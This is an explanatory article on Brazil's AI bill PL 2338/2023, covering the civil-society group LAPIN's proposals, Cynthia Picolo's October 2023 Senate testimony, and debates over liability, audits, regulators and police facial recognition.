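# Cynthia Picolo and LAPIN on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

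## The bill, the Senate committee and LAPIN

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill that would set general national rules for how companies and public bodies develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). "PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, Portuguese for "bill". Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it in May 2023. The Senate passed a revised version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

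The Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet (LAPIN), a research and advocacy organisation in Brasília, was one of the groups that tried to shape the bill. Its director, Cynthia Picolo, co-wrote the main civil-society analysis of the bill and testified before the Senate committee that revised it. LAPIN supported the bill but wanted it to go further in several areas, notably facial recognition and policing.

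### From a list of principles to a bill

Congress had already considered an AI bill, PL 21/2020, proposed by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck. On 29 September 2021 the Chamber passed a version by Luísa Canziani, the bill's rapporteur (the legislator who drafts the report on a bill and any revised text). It was short and consisted mostly of principles. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) set out the case against PL 21/2020 in LAPIN's August 2023 technical note on PL 2338/2023. Azevedo is Cynthia Picolo, whose full name is given there as Cynthia Picolo Gonzaga de Azevedo.

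The three authors object that the Chamber handled PL 21/2020 under an urgency procedure, without broad public participation, and that the resulting bill gave people no practical way to exercise their rights. The bill did not require an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how a system is likely to affect people's rights and what its owner will do to reduce harm. It also made those who build or run AI systems liable only if they were at fault. Anyone harmed by a system would have had to prove that someone was to blame for the failure, even where the developers themselves could not fully explain how the system worked.

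This is an advocate's account, but people with other interests described PL 21/2020 in much the same way. They disagreed about whether a text of principles was bad. This disagreement recurred throughout a Senate hearing on 26 October 2023, transcribed in Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). Adriana Rollo, speaking for the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, asked for a flexible law based more on principles. In her view, the Civil Code, the consumer code and the data protection law already offered remedies for harm. Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the council that oversees Brazil's public prosecutors, pointed out that the Constitution already contains the relevant principles and asked whether it might be better to widen the debate and wait for harms to appear.

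Picolo took the opposite side at the same hearing, arguing that the new law could not consist of principles alone and had to spell out how principles, rights and liability would take effect. Badaró's point somewhat supports her argument. If the Constitution already contains the principles, a statute that repeats them adds very little, and legislators must choose between concrete rules and no new law.

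The Senate, which had to review PL 21/2020 next, moved more slowly. Pacheco created a commission of 18 jurists, which started work on 17 February 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The commission held public hearings and a seminar with foreign specialists. On 6 December 2022, it published a report with a draft to replace PL 21/2020 and two other bills, one from 2019 and one from 2021. Pacheco then filed the draft as his own bill. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's progress, dates the filing to 3 May 2023; the LAPIN note gives 6 May.

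Critics stressed that the commission had consisted of lawyers. Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo and a lawyer herself, told the October hearing that the draft rested on the fiction that everything in AI can be reduced to a fully traceable path. She blamed the absence of scientists. Senator Izalci Lucas complained that the Senate had begun with a legal focus before anyone knew what it was regulating. The criticism has some force for the bill's technical demands, such as traceability, but much less for whether a person may challenge a decision made about them, which is a question for lawyers and legislators.

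In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary internal committee on AI (CTIA, after its Portuguese name) to review the competing texts. Its mandate was for up to 120 days, but it kept revising the bill until December 2024. On 16 August the Senate's presidency sent it Pacheco's bill together with PL 21/2020 and four others, and a week later Senator Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur. Senator Carlos Viana chaired the committee, with Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, as his deputy. The committee held ten public hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023. The first dealt with the jurists' report, and Picolo spoke at the seventh.

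### How a bill moves between the two houses

A bill can start in either house, and the other house then reviews it. Under Article 65 of Brazil's Constitution, the reviewing house debates and votes on the text in a single round. If it approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president of the Republic, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. If it rejects the text, the bill fails. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the house where it started, which accepts or rejects the changes.

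The choice of bill determined which house would have the final say. PL 21/2020 started in the Chamber, so a Senate rewrite of it would have gone back to the deputies for a final decision. PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate, so the senators decide on any changes the Chamber makes. According to the Senado Federal, when the Senate approved Pacheco's bill, it also declared PL 21/2020 and six other bills moot and archived them. The Chamber received the approved text for review on 17 March 2025.

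### What the bill contained as filed

Pacheco (2023) gave the law two aims in the first article of *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*: to protect fundamental rights and to guarantee safe and reliable AI systems. Ten "foundations" and twelve principles follow. The text is fairly similar to PL 21/2020 up to that point, but the rest is different.

The bill gives everyone affected by an AI system a set of rights, whatever the system's level of risk. These include the right to know in advance that they are dealing with an AI system, to receive an explanation of its decisions, to contest them, and to be free from discrimination. Suppliers and operators of AI systems have duties that increase with the risk of the use. The bill prohibits uses of "excessive risk", such as a public authority ranking citizens by their social behaviour and restricting their access to public services on that basis. "High-risk"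 uses, the next level down, are lawful but carry extra duties, including an algorithmic impact assessment. The high-risk list as filed was long and included critical infrastructure, education, hiring, health care, the courts and credit ratings.

The bill also provided for a supervisory authority but left the government to designate it. In October 2023, Picolo described the choice of regulator as an unsolved puzzle. The bill also included a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test products under supervision and adapted rules. Picolo cited the sandbox in reply to the complaint that the bill neglected innovation.

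Specialists call the two halves of this design risk-based and rights-based regulation. Under **risk-based** regulation, legislators sort uses of AI by the harm they can do and set duties for each class. If a bank uses AI to give loan applicants credit scores, for example, a low score can keep someone from buying a home, so the bank has to test the system, keep records and assess its effects. A streaming service that recommends songs has far fewer duties. The bank answers to a regulator for meeting its duties, and the applicant may never learn about them.

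**Rights-based** regulation gives the credit applicant herself rights against the bank. She can demand to know that an automated system produced her score and why it was low, and she can challenge the result. She has these rights regardless of how legislators classify credit scoring.

Both approaches are useful because each can catch problems the other misses. A regulator who inspects the scoring model may miss an applicant whose file contains a mistake. That applicant can contest her own score, but she can't see that the model marks down everyone in her neighbourhood. Azevedo and colleagues consider the bill's attempt to reconcile the two approaches one of its advances on earlier proposals. They also mention reported cases of discrimination in Brazilian credit models.

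At the October hearing, Estela Aranha, then a special adviser on digital rights at the Justice Ministry, argued that Brazil in particular needed the rights because it had no equivalent to those in the European Union's data protection regulation. That regulation already gave people several of the rights, including human review of automated decisions, so the EU's AI Act could do without them, she said. Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for the study of competition, consumer affairs and trade, believed that no other country had created such rights in an AI law. She accepted the bill's risk-based premise but thought it was poorly connected to the rights.

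### LAPIN, the coalition and Picolo

LAPIN's *Carta de interesse em participar das eleições do CGI.br*, a letter about elections to the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy, describes the organisation as an independent, multidisciplinary centre for "research and action". LAPIN is a non-profit association, and Picolo signed the letter as its legal representative. LAPIN appears to date from 2020, the year given for a co-founder's membership in VUB's *Laboratorio de Políticas Públicas e Internet*, an entry in the Brussels university's research directory. According to Datasphere Initiative's *Laboratory for Public Policy and the Internet*, researchers, lawyers and engineers contribute to LAPIN's work, along with people from government and business.

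LAPIN is an advocacy group with ties to government. Picolo told the senators that it was supporting an assessment of Brazil's readiness for AI under a method devised by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, who wrote the technical note with Picolo and Gabriela Buarque, is a co-founder of LAPIN and has advised on the Brazilian AI strategy, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira*. Such work gives LAPIN access to government and knowledge of how ministries operate, but does not make it a neutral party on the bill.

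LAPIN belongs to the Rights in Network Coalition (*Coalizão Direitos na Rede*), an alliance of Brazilian digital-rights groups. Another member is the Institute for Research on Internet and Society (Iris), whose research coordinator, Fernanda Rodrigues, spoke at the same hearing as Picolo. The coalition published a letter supporting the bill in June 2023, two months before the technical note, and sent its own speaker, Paula Guedes, to a Senate hearing in July 2024.

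Picolo appeared before the committee in October 2023 as LAPIN's *diretora-presidente*, its chief executive. She had ten minutes to speak by video link and chose four subjects: the environment, labour, cultural diversity and the coordination of regulators.

She spent the most time on the environment. She told the senators that a data centre under construction in Uruguay would use up to 7.6 million litres of water a day in summer, as much drinking water as 55,000 people use. She also repeated a well-known estimate that training a large AI model emits nearly five times as much carbon dioxide as an average car does in its lifetime. The technical note takes the same figure from a 2019 magazine article, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2023, but her proposals do not depend on it. She wanted the bill to require companies to disclose the energy their systems consume, the equipment they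 use and where they host their data. She also wanted the regulator to have the power to limit the use of natural resources, after consulting technical experts and civil society. She argued that without this power the regulator would only collect documents.

Picolo cited a national survey that counted 1.5 million Brazilians working through digital platforms and apps in 2022. She said workers managed by an algorithm should know its parameters and help set them, perhaps through a council. She also warned that AI systems could help erase indigenous languages, of which Brazil has about 274. On regulation, she said existing agencies know their own sectors best and should keep their powers, but a central body had to coordinate them or the rules would fragment. Pontes, who was chairing the hearing, had just said that a single agency could hardly work across every sector, and favoured a council of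 the existing ones. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both leave enforcement with the sector agencies. Picolo's coordinating body would also set strategy and priorities.

Her speech did not mention facial recognition, although the technical note treats it as one of the bill's main unsettled points. At that hearing it was Rodrigues who called for a ban on police use of it. She referred the senators to "the coalition's" technical note, drawn up by LAPIN, and added that it also sought to prohibit credit scoring.

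Because one document goes by several names, it is easy to credit Picolo with more than she said. The hearing transcript is evidence of her position, while the technical note is evidence of LAPIN's. Three people wrote the note for the coalition and with its support, and readers cannot tell their individual views apart in the text. A statement by the coalition shows what its member groups could agree on, and Picolo or LAPIN alone might have worded it differently. Picolo spoke more than seven months before Gomes presented his first revised text in June 2024, so her testimony is about Pacheco's original bill and is not evidence of her views on the later versions.

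## Rights for everyone and duties by risk: the design LAPIN defended

LAPIN defended the bill largely because it would help people with complaints about AI systems. Under a principle such as non-discrimination, a bank knows roughly how to behave, but a rejected loan applicant doesn't know what she can demand or what happens if the bank ignores her. Azevedo and colleagues welcomed Pacheco's text because it specified both, and they especially liked that its rights cover every AI system. If the rights applied only to "high-risk" systems, anyone harmed by a system that legislators had left off the list would have none of them.

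The three authors still thought the wording left people out. Article 7 gave people a right to information before they contract for or use an AI system. A commuter whose face is scanned by a station camera does neither, nor does someone whose bank scores her credit without telling her. The authors wanted to extend the right to anyone who interacts with a system or whose personal data it processes. They also warned against "opacity through transparency", where a company hands over so much documentation that nobody can read it all. Their main remedy was to require clear and accessible language, a duty that is hard to enforce.

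The bill also said the regulator could count joining a voluntary code of practice as a sign of a company's good faith when setting a penalty. The authors would have counted it only if the company could prove it had tried to put the code into effect.

### Audits, outside researchers and state systems

The bill listed "auditability" as a principle but did little to develop it. Azevedo and colleagues proposed that the regulator should be able to audit a system itself or order the company to commission an external audit, because a person who asks for an explanation depends on what the company chooses to disclose. An auditor might read internal documents to see how staff review automated decisions, search the training data for racial bias, or measure how accurate the results are.

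One of companies' two common defences against this kind of scrutiny is that the system is a "black box" whose results nobody can trace. The authors replied that auditors can often judge whether results are lawful without knowing how the system reached them. For example, researchers can use bots to test whether a music platform recommends fewer women. Their reply also weakens Bliacheriene's complaint that the bill assumed everything in AI was traceable. Two months before she made that complaint, LAPIN had proposed deleting the bill's separate principle of traceability, partly because the principle of auditability already covered it.

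The other defence is trade secrecy, which LAPIN's draft treats more cautiously than its main demand suggests. One clause would let the regulator audit a system regardless of industrial secrets, but another would protect those secrets unless the regulator had a well-founded suspicion of a breach and strictly needed access to check it. Anyone who saw the material would have to keep it confidential. A company could therefore use secrecy to limit the scope of a routine audit, but not to block an audit altogether.

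The regulator would also accredit universities, research centres and civil-society groups to take part in audits and see audit data. The paper cited the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives outsiders a similar role in investigating large platforms. It also cited cases in which outsiders had found racial bias in automated systems. The American newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, discriminated against Black people. Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces, and independent researchers later confirmed it.

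These are good reasons to involve outsiders, but they also expose a gap in LAPIN's draft. ProPublica's research created the suspicion about COMPAS. Under the proposed wording, a company would have to disclose its secrets only to the regulator, and only once a suspicion existed. It could still refuse an accredited university that was looking for a problem nobody had reported. LAPIN also had an interest in this proposal, since it is the kind of organisation that could seek accreditation.

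The authors wanted stricter openness from the state. Every public body would have to publish an entry on its own website for each AI system it built or used. The entry would cover:

- how the system works, what data it processes and what risks it poses;
- who supplied it, how the body acquired it and at what price;
- who else can get access to the personal data;
- how much energy the system has used since its development began;
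- how people can contest its use; and
- the algorithmic impact assessment, if the system is high-risk.

This would create many small public registers, so anyone who wanted to know how many agencies had bought the same product would have to search them one by one. The authors also wanted public bodies to prefer open-source software and to publish training data with personal details removed, but the article they drafted included neither requirement.

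### An independent regulator

Article 32 left the choice of supervisory authority to the government. Azevedo and colleagues wanted the article to guarantee the authority's independence, because it would have to supervise ministries as well as companies. They asked for an *autarquia*, a public body with its own legal identity and budget. Its directors would have security of tenure, and nobody could appeal its decisions to a minister.

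They wrote that enlarging the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), rather than creating a new institution, would be acceptable if it received wider powers, more money and more expert staff. Without a larger budget, the ANPD could hardly carry out the audits that LAPIN had in mind.

### Who pays for the harm

Article 27 sets the liability rule according to the risk level of the system that caused the damage. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, the supplier or operator is strictly liable, so it must pay even if it was careful. For all other systems, the bill presumes that whoever caused the damage was at fault. A company can escape liability by proving that it was not careless, negligent or incompetent.

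Suppose a nurse loses a chance at a job because a hospital's recruitment software misreads and discards her CV. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so she has to show that she suffered a loss and that the software caused it. Thorough testing of the program would not free the hospital or its supplier from liability.

Now suppose she loses the job because a program that summarises local news confuses her with a woman convicted of theft. News summaries are not on the list. She again has to prove her loss and its cause, and the court presumes that the publisher was at fault. If the publisher shows that it tested the program properly and had editors check the results, she may get nothing.

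Either rule would help her more than PL 21/2020, under which she would have had to prove the fault herself. Azevedo and colleagues accepted that this was progress but doubted that Article 27 improved on existing Brazilian law. Article 927 of the Civil Code imposes strict liability on anyone whose normal activity, by its nature, creates a risk to other people's rights. A judge might well decide that publishing unchecked automated news about named people is such an activity. Azevedo and colleagues feared that Article 27 would make fault the general rule for AI and strict liability the exception. They noted the article's resemblance to a European Parliament resolution of May 2022 and questioned whether the model suited Brazil.

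They also objected to a phrase that makes each company strictly liable only to the extent of its participation in the damage. If the hospital bought its software from a supplier who had built it on another company's model, the nurse might have to establish what each of them contributed, even though she is the person least able to find out.

These doubts are serious, but the authors offered no new wording for Article 27, although they printed replacement text next to the original for most of the articles they criticised. Senators who shared their concerns therefore had no alternative text from LAPIN to adopt.

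Adriana Rollo criticised the same article from the opposite direction at the October hearing. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), the verbatim record, she pointed out that the consumer code already imposes strict liability when a consumer is involved. She asked why the ordinary fault rule should not apply to a contract between two companies just because it concerned AI, especially when the supplier might be a start-up and the weaker party. This is a good point about business contracts, where the two sides can negotiate who bears a loss, but it does not apply to the nurse, who has no contract with the software supplier.

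Rollo also argued that nobody holds the knife maker Tramontina responsible for a stabbing. The comparison works when someone misuses a sound product, but if the recruitment software itself misreads CVs, the fault may lie in how the developer built it. Rollo and LAPIN agreed that the bill's two categories, supplier and operator, were too few and that the law should treat developers separately. She wanted to protect developers who no longer had a part in how others used their work, while LAPIN wanted to make clear what each company was responsible for.

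### Picolo's testimony on 26 October 2023

Picolo said little about audits or liability in her ten minutes before the Senate committee. Her four themes overlapped with the technical note, but on the environment and labour she asked for more than she and her co-authors had asked for in August.

On the environment, the note proposed requiring companies to publish their energy and water use and describe what they were doing to reduce it. Picolo went further and called for limits. She also asked that the algorithmic impact assessment include the usage figures and that data centres be mapped to help auditors. She reminded the senators of a case in which a supplier to large technology companies had illegally bought gold from Yanomami land.

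Both of her main figures were out of date. Her comparison of training emissions with those of a car comes from a 2019 estimate for an automated search through many possible model designs, which takes far more computing than training one model. David Patterson and colleagues corrected that estimate sharply downwards in 2021, two years before she spoke.

The water figure was accurate for a plan Google had already dropped. The Star's *In Latin America, data centre plans fuel water worries* (2023), published nearly four weeks before the hearing, traced the figure to Google's initial plans, which had come to light through a freedom-of-information request. Uruguay's industry ministry said the company had withdrawn the original project. Picolo told the senators that the data centre was under construction, but Google was still redesigning it.

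BNamericas reported in *Uruguay approves reformulated Google datacenter project* that the new design had one data centre instead of two, a third of the original capacity, and air cooling instead of water cooling. Experts cited by Quaiser and Mergenthaler (2025) in *How AI boom is impacting Latin America, US* warned that air cooling raises energy demand and emissions.

The full story still supports much of Picolo's argument. The public learned about the water use only because someone filed a request, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory. According to BNamericas' *Google starts construction of US$850mn Uruguay datacenter*, Google changed its design after the environment ministry refused a licence over the water, so a regulator's power to refuse achieved what disclosure alone might not have. The case is weaker evidence that an AI regulator needs the same power, because the ministry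 was acting as an environmental regulator through a licensing process.

In August, Azevedo and colleagues had suggested that platform work probably needed its own law. They asked AI developers only to report on the data labellers and content moderators they employed, including their numbers, pay and conditions. Picolo told the senators that these jobs were badly paid and harmed workers' physical and mental health, since some workers have to look at violent material.

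She then turned to people whose work an algorithm manages, such as Uber drivers, whom the company's system rates and assigns to rides. She had a workers' council in mind, but did not say whether it could block a decision or only comment on it.

**Language and culture.** The note proposed a new principle protecting Brazil's cultural diversity, because AI systems learn mostly from dominant cultures and may help erase traditional knowledge. Picolo took up the testimony of Time'i Assurini, an indigenous speaker at the previous day's hearing, and argued that losing languages and cultural expression could directly affect indigenous peoples' self-determination. She called for protective mechanisms but did not name any. This was her least developed proposal, and it came close to the kind of general principle she said was not enough.

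Picolo's last theme was the coordination of regulators, on which she answered Senator Pontes, who preferred a council of existing regulators to a single agency. He argued that a space agency can work because space is a distinct field, but that a single AI agency could not know every sector and would interfere with the other agencies. Picolo suggested that working groups of specialists could advise the coordinating body she favored. She said the UNESCO assessment that LAPIN was supporting had already found a fragmented system in Brazil.

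This addresses his worry about expertise, but two problems remain. The bill would give the central authority power to inspect and punish, and Picolo wanted sector regulators to keep all of their own powers, so it is unclear which regulator would act first if a bank's credit model broke the law. Pontes also suggested housing his council in the GSI (the presidency's security office) or another existing body. A council inside the presidency would lack the independence that LAPIN's note demanded, and Picolo did not raise this.

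She also responded to the complaint that the bill did too little to create opportunities. She agreed that creating opportunities was not the purpose of a law and said it was a task for public policy, including the Brazilian AI strategy.

### The objections she did not answer

Marcela Mattiuzzo had opened the hearing by criticizing the bill's basic design. Duties rose with risk, she said, but people had the same rights against every system, and the bill gave no guidance on how to adapt those rights to each level of risk. A company running a harmless system could reasonably ask how much it had to explain, and to whom.

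Estela Aranha addressed this point, though Picolo did not. Aranha said that rights are general by nature and that what they require depends on how a system affects the person. For example, if an algorithm sets a worker's pay, the worker must be able to find out how much a job will pay, while other systems require less disclosure.

Picolo's comparison with Europe, where data protection law already granted such rights, explains why the jurists put them into an AI bill. However, she understated the protection Brazilian law already gave. Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, but it does not guarantee that a human will do it. LAPIN wanted the AI bill to include a right to human review.

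Aranha's answer also fits part of the bill's text. People may contest a decision only if it has legal effects or significantly affects their interests, so the right to contest already varies with the stakes. The bill's list of rights sets no such threshold for explanations. Mattiuzzo was right that this needed work, but legislators could fix it by adding a threshold or letting the regulator define a sufficient explanation, without limiting the rights to high-risk systems.

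Ana Carla Bliacheriene and Rollo both spoke after Picolo, who made no closing remarks. Bliacheriene supported risk-based regulation but said the jurists had not practised it. In her account, the proper method is to identify the risks and collect data, analyse them, look for ways to reduce the risks, and only then draft a law. She thought the jurists had instead written a bill based on fear and punishment. She also argued that the high-risk label would hold back AI in public services, above all in the overloaded courts, where software could help release prisoners on the day their sentences end.

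LAPIN's note contains only a partial reply. An algorithmic impact assessment would apply something like her method to each high-risk system, and courts could keep using AI if they met the extra duties. But an assessment of one system cannot show that legislators drew up the list properly. The note supports some of its own categories with documented cases of discrimination, including those behind [its proposed bans](#), but it does not compare risks across the whole list or weigh them against the benefits, so her criticism of the method still holds.

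Rollo objected that the list covered whole sectors. She gave the example of a Brazilian start-up's software that reads breast-cancer test results and medical reports so that patients can start treatment sooner. It makes no diagnosis, and she said it carried no risk, but the bill would class it as high-risk because it is used in health care. Leonardo Parentoni, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, supported her and said the law should be stricter only where a system replaces most or all of a human decision.

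Rollo read the health clause correctly, since it covers health applications in general, but her claim of zero risk is much less convincing. If the software overlooks an urgent report, the patient may wait longer, and Rollo herself had linked such delays to higher mortality. Aranha pointed out that even the United States, which regulates more lightly, examines medical AI closely. The Food and Drug Administration asks developers where their data came from, whether it represents the patients, and how the product performs in clinical conditions.

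Rollo's second example was a robot that crosses fields looking for pests, which she feared would count as a high-risk autonomous vehicle. The bill lists autonomous vehicles as high-risk only when their use could endanger people's physical safety, so a robot working in an empty field would probably not qualify. The health clause had no similar condition, and adding one would have answered much of her objection. In her closing remarks, Bliacheriene suggested more generally that the law should classify activities rather than sectors. The text the Senate passed in December 2024 moved in that direction by allowing the same kind of system to fall into different risk levels depending on its use, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported.

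## Which police uses of AI should be banned

LAPIN was willing to let hospitals and courts use high-risk AI if they met extra duties. But Azevedo and colleagues asked Congress to ban several police uses because they thought no duties would be enough. They were mainly concerned with facial recognition, which Picolo did not raise in her Senate testimony.

Facial recognition systems verify or identify people from images of their faces (Fundação Heinrich Böll, 2024). A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored face. Police cameras are used for the harder task of comparing every passing face with the faces on a watch list. Software turns each face into numbers, such as the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, and alerts an officer if they are similar enough to those of a face on the list. Police can do this live or run recorded footage through the software later.

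### Articles 14, 15 and 17 as filed

Article 14 of Pacheco's bill set out its outright bans. It prohibited using AI to push people into dangerous behaviour through subliminal techniques or by exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability. It also prohibited public authorities from ranking citizens by their social behaviour.

Article 15 restricted but did not ban police use of cameras to identify people remotely and continuously in publicly accessible spaces. A specific federal law had to provide for it, and a judge had to authorise it in connection with the prosecution of an individual. Police also had to be prosecuting a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, searching for crime victims or missing people, or responding to a crime in progress. An official had to review the match before anyone acted on it. Brazil did not have the required federal law, so Article 15 would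 have stopped continuous facial recognition by police until Congress passed one.

Article 17 classed predictive policing only as "high-risk". Its list of high-risk uses included software that estimates how likely a person is to offend or reoffend, and tools that search large datasets for hidden patterns in crimes. It is strange that a public body could not score a woman's social behaviour to decide whether she gets a benefit, but the police could score her likelihood of committing a crime, when she might lose her freedom as a result.

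Azevedo and colleagues objected that listing these uses as high-risk amounted to approving them. They were partly right, because once a statute regulates a tool, it becomes harder to persuade a court that the tool is unlawful. But police were already using facial recognition without any specific law, so the list would have added duties to an existing practice.

### The bans LAPIN proposed

The three authors wanted to add five prohibitions to Article 14:

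- AI that recognises emotions;
- biometric identification for public security, whether live or retrospective;
- AI that assesses a person's risk of offending or reoffending, or profiles their personality or criminal past, for policing and criminal investigation;
- AI for analytic studies of crimes relating to individuals; and
- lethal autonomous systems.

They also wanted the regulator to be able to add new prohibitions later.

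The biometric clause bans more than the authors' argument justifies. They were mainly worried about mass surveillance in public spaces, where cameras check everyone who walks past, but the clause doesn't mention mass surveillance or public spaces. It would also stop a detective from comparing a single image from a murder scene with photographs of known suspects. Read literally, it would even prohibit AI that matches fingerprints. The authors were right to worry about recorded footage, which police can use to reconstruct someone's movements over weeks, but legislators could restrict such searches without banning them all.

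The clause on analytic studies has the same problem. The authors feared that software trained on biased records would send more police to Black and poor neighbourhoods. That is a reason to ban programs that direct patrols, but a much weaker one for banning programs that trace payments in money-laundering cases. Their list also omitted a neighbouring high-risk item, which let administrative authorities predict offences from personal profiles.

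They had a better argument against scoring individuals, which was that criminal law should punish people for what they do and not for what they are. This argument would hold even if the scores were accurate. André Fernandes, who directs a research institute in Recife that belongs to the coalition, gave Brasil de Fato the example of Eric Loomis. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge used a COMPAS risk score in sentencing him to six years in prison.

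The authors cited a 2019 scientific review and argued that nobody can reliably read emotions from facial expressions alone. They also wanted to delete a paragraph of Article 7 that required notice to anyone exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, because requiring notice implied that these uses were allowed. But they did not propose banning biometric categorisation, which sorts people by bodily traits, so it would have remained lawful and people would have lost the specific right to know about it.

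They argued against lethal autonomous systems because such weapons threaten the right to life with very little human control, and nobody can hold their operators fully responsible.

### The arguments against facial recognition

In many tests, facial recognition has made more mistakes with Black people and women. Azevedo and colleagues cited *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial systems by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The highest error rate for any system was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Negri and Winter mistake these maximums for averages in *Falhas da regulamentação da inteligência artificial no combate à discriminação algorítmica*. But Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether software could classify a person's gender, which is a different task from finding a face on a watch list.

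The note's other main figure, which is more relevant but just as old, comes from a police trial in Wales, where more than nine in ten of nearly 2,500 alerts pointed to an innocent person. Software that rarely misreads a face can still produce mostly false alerts if few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose police scan 100,000 people at a carnival, 20 of whom are wanted, and the software finds 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags one innocent person in every 1,000, officers get about 100 false alerts, so roughly 85% of all alerts are wrong. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, they get about ten, and the share falls to 36%.

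Better software therefore weakens this argument considerably. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from about three million faces in the year to September 2025. But eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, so the bias had not gone away.

The Brazilian evidence is less precise. Rodrigues (2025) reported on a study by the Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC, a research centre in Rio de Janeiro. In April 2025, the researchers counted at least 376 active facial recognition projects that could watch nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population. At the end of 2023, there were 165 projects that could watch 47 million people.

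CESeC also recorded 24 errors between 2019 and April 2025. In the best-known case, military police took João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, from the stands during a football final in Sergipe in April 2024. They searched him roughly and made him prove who he was before telling him the stadium's system had mistaken him for a fugitive. The state then suspended police use of the technology.

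A year later, cameras in a São Paulo health centre wrongly matched an 80-year-old man with a wanted rapist, and police held him for ten hours. The case appears in Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), a joint statement with the coalition. These cases show how much harm a false match can do, but police would have to publish all their alerts, right and wrong, to show how often one happens. The public defenders and CESeC said that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition involved a mistaken identity, but that figure is hard to compare with London's without the number of stops.

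**Police databases.** Even accurate matching software can flag an innocent person if his photograph is in the suspect records by mistake. Negri and Winter describe the case of Alexandre Camargo, who spent 37 days in pre-trial detention because the Civil Police's records of suspects mistakenly included his identity-card photograph. In its note, LAPIN also warned of a possible loop in which police stop more Black people, add more of them to their records and then use those records to decide whom to stop. Police could reduce this problem through better record-keeping, including removing old and unjustified entries.

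**Constant identification.** A camera has to scan everyone to find one wanted person. Azevedo and colleagues argued that people who know this may stay away from a protest, even if they have done nothing wrong. They offered no measurement of how many do, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Accuracy makes this worry worse, because a system that never fails can follow anyone. The argument is mainly about live cameras and large stores of footage, so it gives little support for banning a search with a single image.

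**Human review.** Supporters of the cameras say trained officers can catch the errors. The authors replied that supervision could not make up for a tool so capable of discriminating, and that an officer whose body camera signals a threat may have only an instant to decide where to point a gun. This argument is convincing for body cameras but less so for a fixed camera in a stadium, where an officer has time to compare two photographs before approaching anyone. The police in Sergipe checked Bastos's identity only after removing and searching him. His case shows that a late check is inadequate, but an earlier one might have spared him the episode.

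### Court orders and crimes in progress

Article 15 required a court's permission even when police wanted to use the cameras against a crime in progress. Azevedo and colleagues called this unconstitutional. The Constitution lets police arrest someone caught in the act without a court order, and the Code of Criminal Procedure gives the same power to any citizen.

They confuse permission to use a tool with permission to arrest. Under Article 15, an officer who saw a robbery could still have arrested the robber on the spot. Brazilian police already need a court order to listen to someone's calls, but not to arrest a person they catch committing a crime. Article 15's court-order requirement would probably have survived this challenge.

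The authors noted, however, that most robberies are over before a judge can answer a request, so police could rarely have used Article 15's exception for crimes in progress. Legislators could fix that by deleting either the exception or the requirement for a court order. LAPIN wanted to delete the exception, but the Senate committee's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed the court order requirement.

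### The Senate's four exceptions

Gomes released a preliminary draft of his substitute text on 24 April 2024 and the formal version in June. The April draft moved crime-risk assessments of individuals and groups from the high-risk list to the prohibitions, which was one of LAPIN's main demands. It also prohibited autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control and AI that helps produce child sexual abuse material.

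The draft banned live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with four exceptions:

- criminal investigations and trials, if a judge gives prior permission, there are reasonable signs that the person took part, no other means can supply the evidence and the offence is not a minor one;
- searches for crime victims and missing people, or a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
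- crimes in progress with a maximum sentence of more than two years; and
- the recapture of escaped defendants and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other restrictions ordered by a court.

Although Gomes called this a ban, it gave the police more freedom than Article 15 had. They no longer needed a specific federal law, and only the first exception required new permission from a judge. Pacheco's bill required an official to review a match before any action against the person. Gomes's draft still required a review but didn't say when, so police could have argued that a check like the one in Sergipe was enough.

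The main campaign against police facial recognition, *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"), responded on 9 May 2024 in a joint letter with Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and four other groups. They asked Gomes to delete all four exceptions because each would let cameras scan whole crowds. They also wanted to prohibit developing and distributing banned systems, not just using them.

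The groups' explanation condemned identification "in real time or not", but their proposed clause banned only live identification. Police could still have identified people in recorded footage, which LAPIN's 2023 clause would have prevented. The letter was also inconsistent on autonomous weapons, calling for an unqualified ban while arguing that a separate law should regulate them after more public debate. The groups were especially worried that Gomes's wording could lead to the use of these weapons in domestic policing.

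Biometric Update reported that calls for a ban continued around the bill's next version, dated 4 July, but the exceptions remained. The text the Senate passed in December 2024 allows live identification for criminal investigations, crimes in progress, searches for missing people and the recapture of fugitives. According to Rodrigues, the public defenders and CESeC concluded that these exceptions work in practice as a broad authorisation.

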